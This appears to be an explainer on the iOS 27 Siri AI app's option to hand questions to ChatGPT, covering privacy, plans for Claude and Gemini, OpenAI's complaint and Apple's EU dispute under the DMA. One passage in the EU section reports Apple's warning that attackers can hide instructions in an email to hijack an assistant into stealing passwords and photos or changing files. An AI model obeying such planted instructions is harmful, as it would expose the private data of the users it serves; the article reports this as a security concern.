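The word "Ask" in Bloomberg's drawing was probably a heading rather than an option, to be read as "Ask Siri" or "Ask ChatGPT". Mendes, in *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*, found a similar menu in the June beta, where users tapped "Ask…" and then chose between Siri and ChatGPT. "Ask" could also have been a default setting that let the phone pick between a search and an AI answer, but nobody has described such a setting in the released software.

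### The same question to Siri and to ChatGPT

Suppose a friend has texted about a potluck, and the user asks, "What should I bring on Saturday?"

If the user chooses Siri, it can use personal context to find the friend's message, see that someone else is bringing dessert, and suggest a salad. It can then save a recipe in Notes. Apple used a potluck as an example in June, but the user in that example had the text open on the screen.

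ChatGPT receives the question but not the friend's message mentioning the potluck, so it can only ask what the occasion is or give general advice. The user has to type in the details or attach a screenshot of the message.

The privacy of a question to ChatGPT depends largely on whether the user has signed in to a ChatGPT account. The table is based on Apple's iPhone guide for iOS 27 and the company's June description of its servers.

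| | Siri | ChatGPT, signed out | ChatGPT, signed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the question | Apple's models, on the phone or in Private Cloud Compute | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Personal data it can use | Messages, emails, photos and more | Only what the user sends | What the user sends, subject to the account's settings |
| Sent along with the question | Not specified | Time zone, country, device type, language, the feature in use and general location | The same, with the request linked to the ChatGPT account |
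| Storage | Apple says its servers keep no personal data | OpenAI must not keep the request or answer unless the law requires it | Depends on the account's settings and OpenAI's policies |
| Training | Not specified | OpenAI must not train on the request | Depends on the account's settings and OpenAI's policies |

Apple hides the phone's IP address from ChatGPT but passes on the general location, partly so that OpenAI can prevent fraud. For people who are signed in to ChatGPT, their ChatGPT settings also cover questions they ask through Siri, so those who have never looked at these settings may want to check them before asking anything private.

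### From ChatGPT to Extensions

Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2024, and ChatGPT became available in Siri with iOS 18.2 that December. If Siri couldn't handle a question, it offered to send the question to ChatGPT. Users could also ask for ChatGPT by name.

In March 2026, Gurman reported that Apple would extend this to other companies. According to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026), someone with the Claude or Gemini app on their iPhone could send it questions through Siri. They would choose the services under Extensions in Settings, where Apple would also provide download links. MacRumors reported that the fine print Gurman quoted from a test version of iOS 27 referred to "agents from installed apps".

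The plan also covered features outside Siri. ChatGPT was already available as an alternative to Apple's own models in Writing Tools, which rewrites text, and Image Playground, which generates images. Three days before WWDC, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that users would be able to choose any AI provider that added support for Extensions.

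Bloomberg was more cautious than this in its illustration. ChatGPT was the only outside service that Bonifield saw in the menu. Gurman mentioned Gemini and Claude only in his text, where he said that Apple had tested them internally. He also wrote that Apple "has been testing ways" to open iOS 27 to agents from the App Store, but he didn't quite predict that it would do so. According to iClarified's (2026) summary, his May 12 report had gone further, saying that users could switch between Siri and services "like ChatGPT or Gemini" by tapping the search bar.

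The short menu is a small hint that Bloomberg worked from a real screen. An illustrator who had only heard about a menu of "external agent choices" would probably have drawn more than one, but a test phone might well have shown only ChatGPT.

### What Apple shipped

Apple didn't announce support for other chatbots on June 8, and Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (2026) called Extensions the "very important feature still missing" from iOS 27. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*, relying on Gurman's reporting, described a settings panel and an App Store section that were in the code but that Apple had switched off from its servers. Apple had also talked to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about giving their apps permission to use the system.

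The Next Web suggested that Apple wanted Siri AI to make an impression on its own first. That guess is reasonable, because Apple had spent two years rebuilding Siri and a list of competitors on launch day would have encouraged people to try something else.

The menu with Siri and ChatGPT appeared in the beta, inside the Siri app. Users touch and hold the "Ask Siri" field, or control-click it on a Mac, then select "Ask…" and choose ChatGPT. Biswas reports in *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app* that the text in the field then changes to "Ask ChatGPT". Neither Biswas nor Mendes mentions a button for this menu in the Search or Ask panel, where Bloomberg had drawn one.

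Biswas found that the beta switched back to Siri whenever she started a new conversation, returned to an old one or reopened the app. Mendes couldn't tell whether this was a bug or what Apple intended. Neither found a way to make ChatGPT the default.

As of December 2026, ChatGPT appears to be the only alternative to Siri in the menu. In October, Apple's iPhone guide named only ChatGPT, although Siri AI's settings already have a section called Extensions, in the plural. On the day iOS 27 came out, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported "substantial code references" to replacing Siri AI with alternatives. Apple has evidently prepared for more services, but the code doesn't show whether or when Apple will allow them.

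### OpenAI's complaint

OpenAI was unhappy with the original integration. According to The Next Web, the company had expected the deal to bring in billions of dollars in subscriptions but believed Apple had made ChatGPT too hard to find. OpenAI complained that users had to ask for ChatGPT by name and that its answers appeared in cramped windows. By June, OpenAI's lawyers were working with an outside firm on their options, which included formally accusing Apple of breach of contract.

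The complaint about the name seems somewhat overstated, since the old Siri also offered ChatGPT without being asked, though only when it couldn't answer a question. Someone who preferred ChatGPT still had to remember to ask for it each time.

The menu that Bloomberg drew would have dealt with much of this. It would have listed ChatGPT next to the Search or Ask field, so people would have come across it without looking. The menu in the Siri app is much easier to miss, because people usually touch and hold a text field to paste something and have little reason to expect a list of AI companies there.

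Users can now hold a whole conversation with ChatGPT in the Siri app, which largely answers the complaint about cramped windows. But Siri AI lacks a setting that is convenient for regular ChatGPT users. With the old Siri, they can turn off Confirm Requests, and Siri will then send questions to ChatGPT without asking first.

The menu also may not bring in many subscriptions. Biswas signed in to her OpenAI account, but the questions she asked through Siri didn't appear in her ChatGPT history. Apple's guide implies that they should, so this may have been a bug in the beta. If it persists, people who want to return to a conversation with ChatGPT will have to remember which app they had it in. Biswas decided to keep using the ChatGPT app for serious work.

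The Next Web thought opening the menu to everyone might make ChatGPT more prominent, but Claude and Gemini would then be listed beside it, and ChatGPT would no longer be Apple's only outside chatbot.

### Choice and confusion

One objection to the menu is that it makes Siri harder to understand. Before Apple announced the menu, a commenter on a MacRumors article complained that the company's AI features were scattered haphazardly and wanted one central chatbot connected to everything on the phone.

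The beta gave this view some support. While Biswas was talking to ChatGPT in the Siri app, she asked, "Is it the Siri app?" and the conversation switched back to Siri. When she told Siri to switch to ChatGPT, it opened the separate ChatGPT app instead of changing the assistant in the conversation.

A more serious problem is that each assistant has no access to the other's messages, as Mendes reported. Suppose someone plans a weekend in Lisbon with Siri, switches to ChatGPT and types, "Make it cheaper." The plan is still on the screen, but ChatGPT hasn't received it and can't determine what "it" refers to. The user has to copy the plan into the new message.

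This separation also protects the user's privacy. The Siri part of the conversation may contain a hotel confirmation from an email or a friend's address, and someone who switches to ChatGPT for one question may not want to send all of that to OpenAI. Apple could ask whether to share the earlier messages, but that would give the user another question to answer.

The argument for letting people choose is that assistants are good at different things. Biswas imagined choosing Siri for tasks on the phone, Claude for coding and ChatGPT for other questions. A menu would let people do this without moving between apps. They could also switch to a better model when one came out instead of waiting for Apple to improve its own.

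The argument for offering a choice seems stronger, because people who never open the menu get Siri. The confusion mainly affects people who want a second assistant, and most of it comes from how Apple built the switch. Much of it would go away if the menu saved the user's choice and clearly marked where one assistant's messages ended.

### Why Siri AI isn't on iPhones in the EU

iPhone and iPad owners in the European Union don't have this menu, because they don't have Siri AI. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law meant to stop the largest technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers, from shutting out rivals. Among other things, gatekeepers have to make their operating systems work with competitors' products, a duty known as interoperability.

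Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators interpreted this duty in an extreme way. According to Apple, they would require the company to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. The assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases and open files.

The access Apple describes is far more than ChatGPT gets from the menu. In the potluck example, ChatGPT now receives a single question. With that access, it could find the friend's text by itself, order the ingredients and reply to the host.

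Apple argued that this would be dangerous because attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or change files. For instance, an attacker might hide instructions in an email for an assistant to read. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce this system gradually over 18 months. The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, refused.

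The Commission gave a different account the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", since the DMA doesn't prohibit new products, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. According to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026), he said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had asked for an exemption instead. The requested exemption was for 18 months or more, according to the Commission's remarks on Michael Tsai's blog (2026).

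Apple and the Commission seem to be describing the same proposal, which Apple calls a gradual introduction and the Commission calls an exemption. Under either description, Siri would have had a head start on its rivals. A critic on Tsai's blog pointed out that Apple would have built the intermediary during those 18 months, and that Apple doesn't approve App Store apps on a developer's promise to follow the rules later.

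Apple's security concern is real, but it also applies to Siri AI, which reads emails and acts in apps. Craig Federighi called its agent-like abilities "experimental", according to The Next Web. Apple therefore has to show that its own safeguards are better than a rival's would be, and that it needs 18 months to extend them to others. In its public statement, Apple doesn't explain why the work would take that long.

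A July Commission decision requiring Google to open Android features to competing AI assistants suggests a possible compromise. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the final version covers twelve of the thirteen features in the April draft, but puts five of them under a certification scheme that Google runs. The Commission was thus willing to let a gatekeeper screen rivals before giving them some kinds of access. The decision doesn't show what the Commission offered Apple in the spring, but it makes "nearly unlimited access" for any AI system seem a poor description of what the Commission now demands, at least on Android.

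The dispute with Apple appears to be unresolved. Apple gave no timeline in June. When it announced the release date in September, Siri AI was still not coming to the EU at launch, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026). Apple's iPhone guide still listed the exclusion in October.

Siri AI is available in the EU on the Mac and Vision Pro, probably because the Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the DMA but not macOS or visionOS. Apple's launch announcement said EU users would also get it on the Apple Watch, but Apple's notice about the DMA, dated the same day, says they won't, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Developers based in the EU can't test Siri AI features for their iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch apps, even if most of their customers live elsewhere.

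Regulatory requirements also kept Siri AI and Apple's other new AI features out of China at launch.
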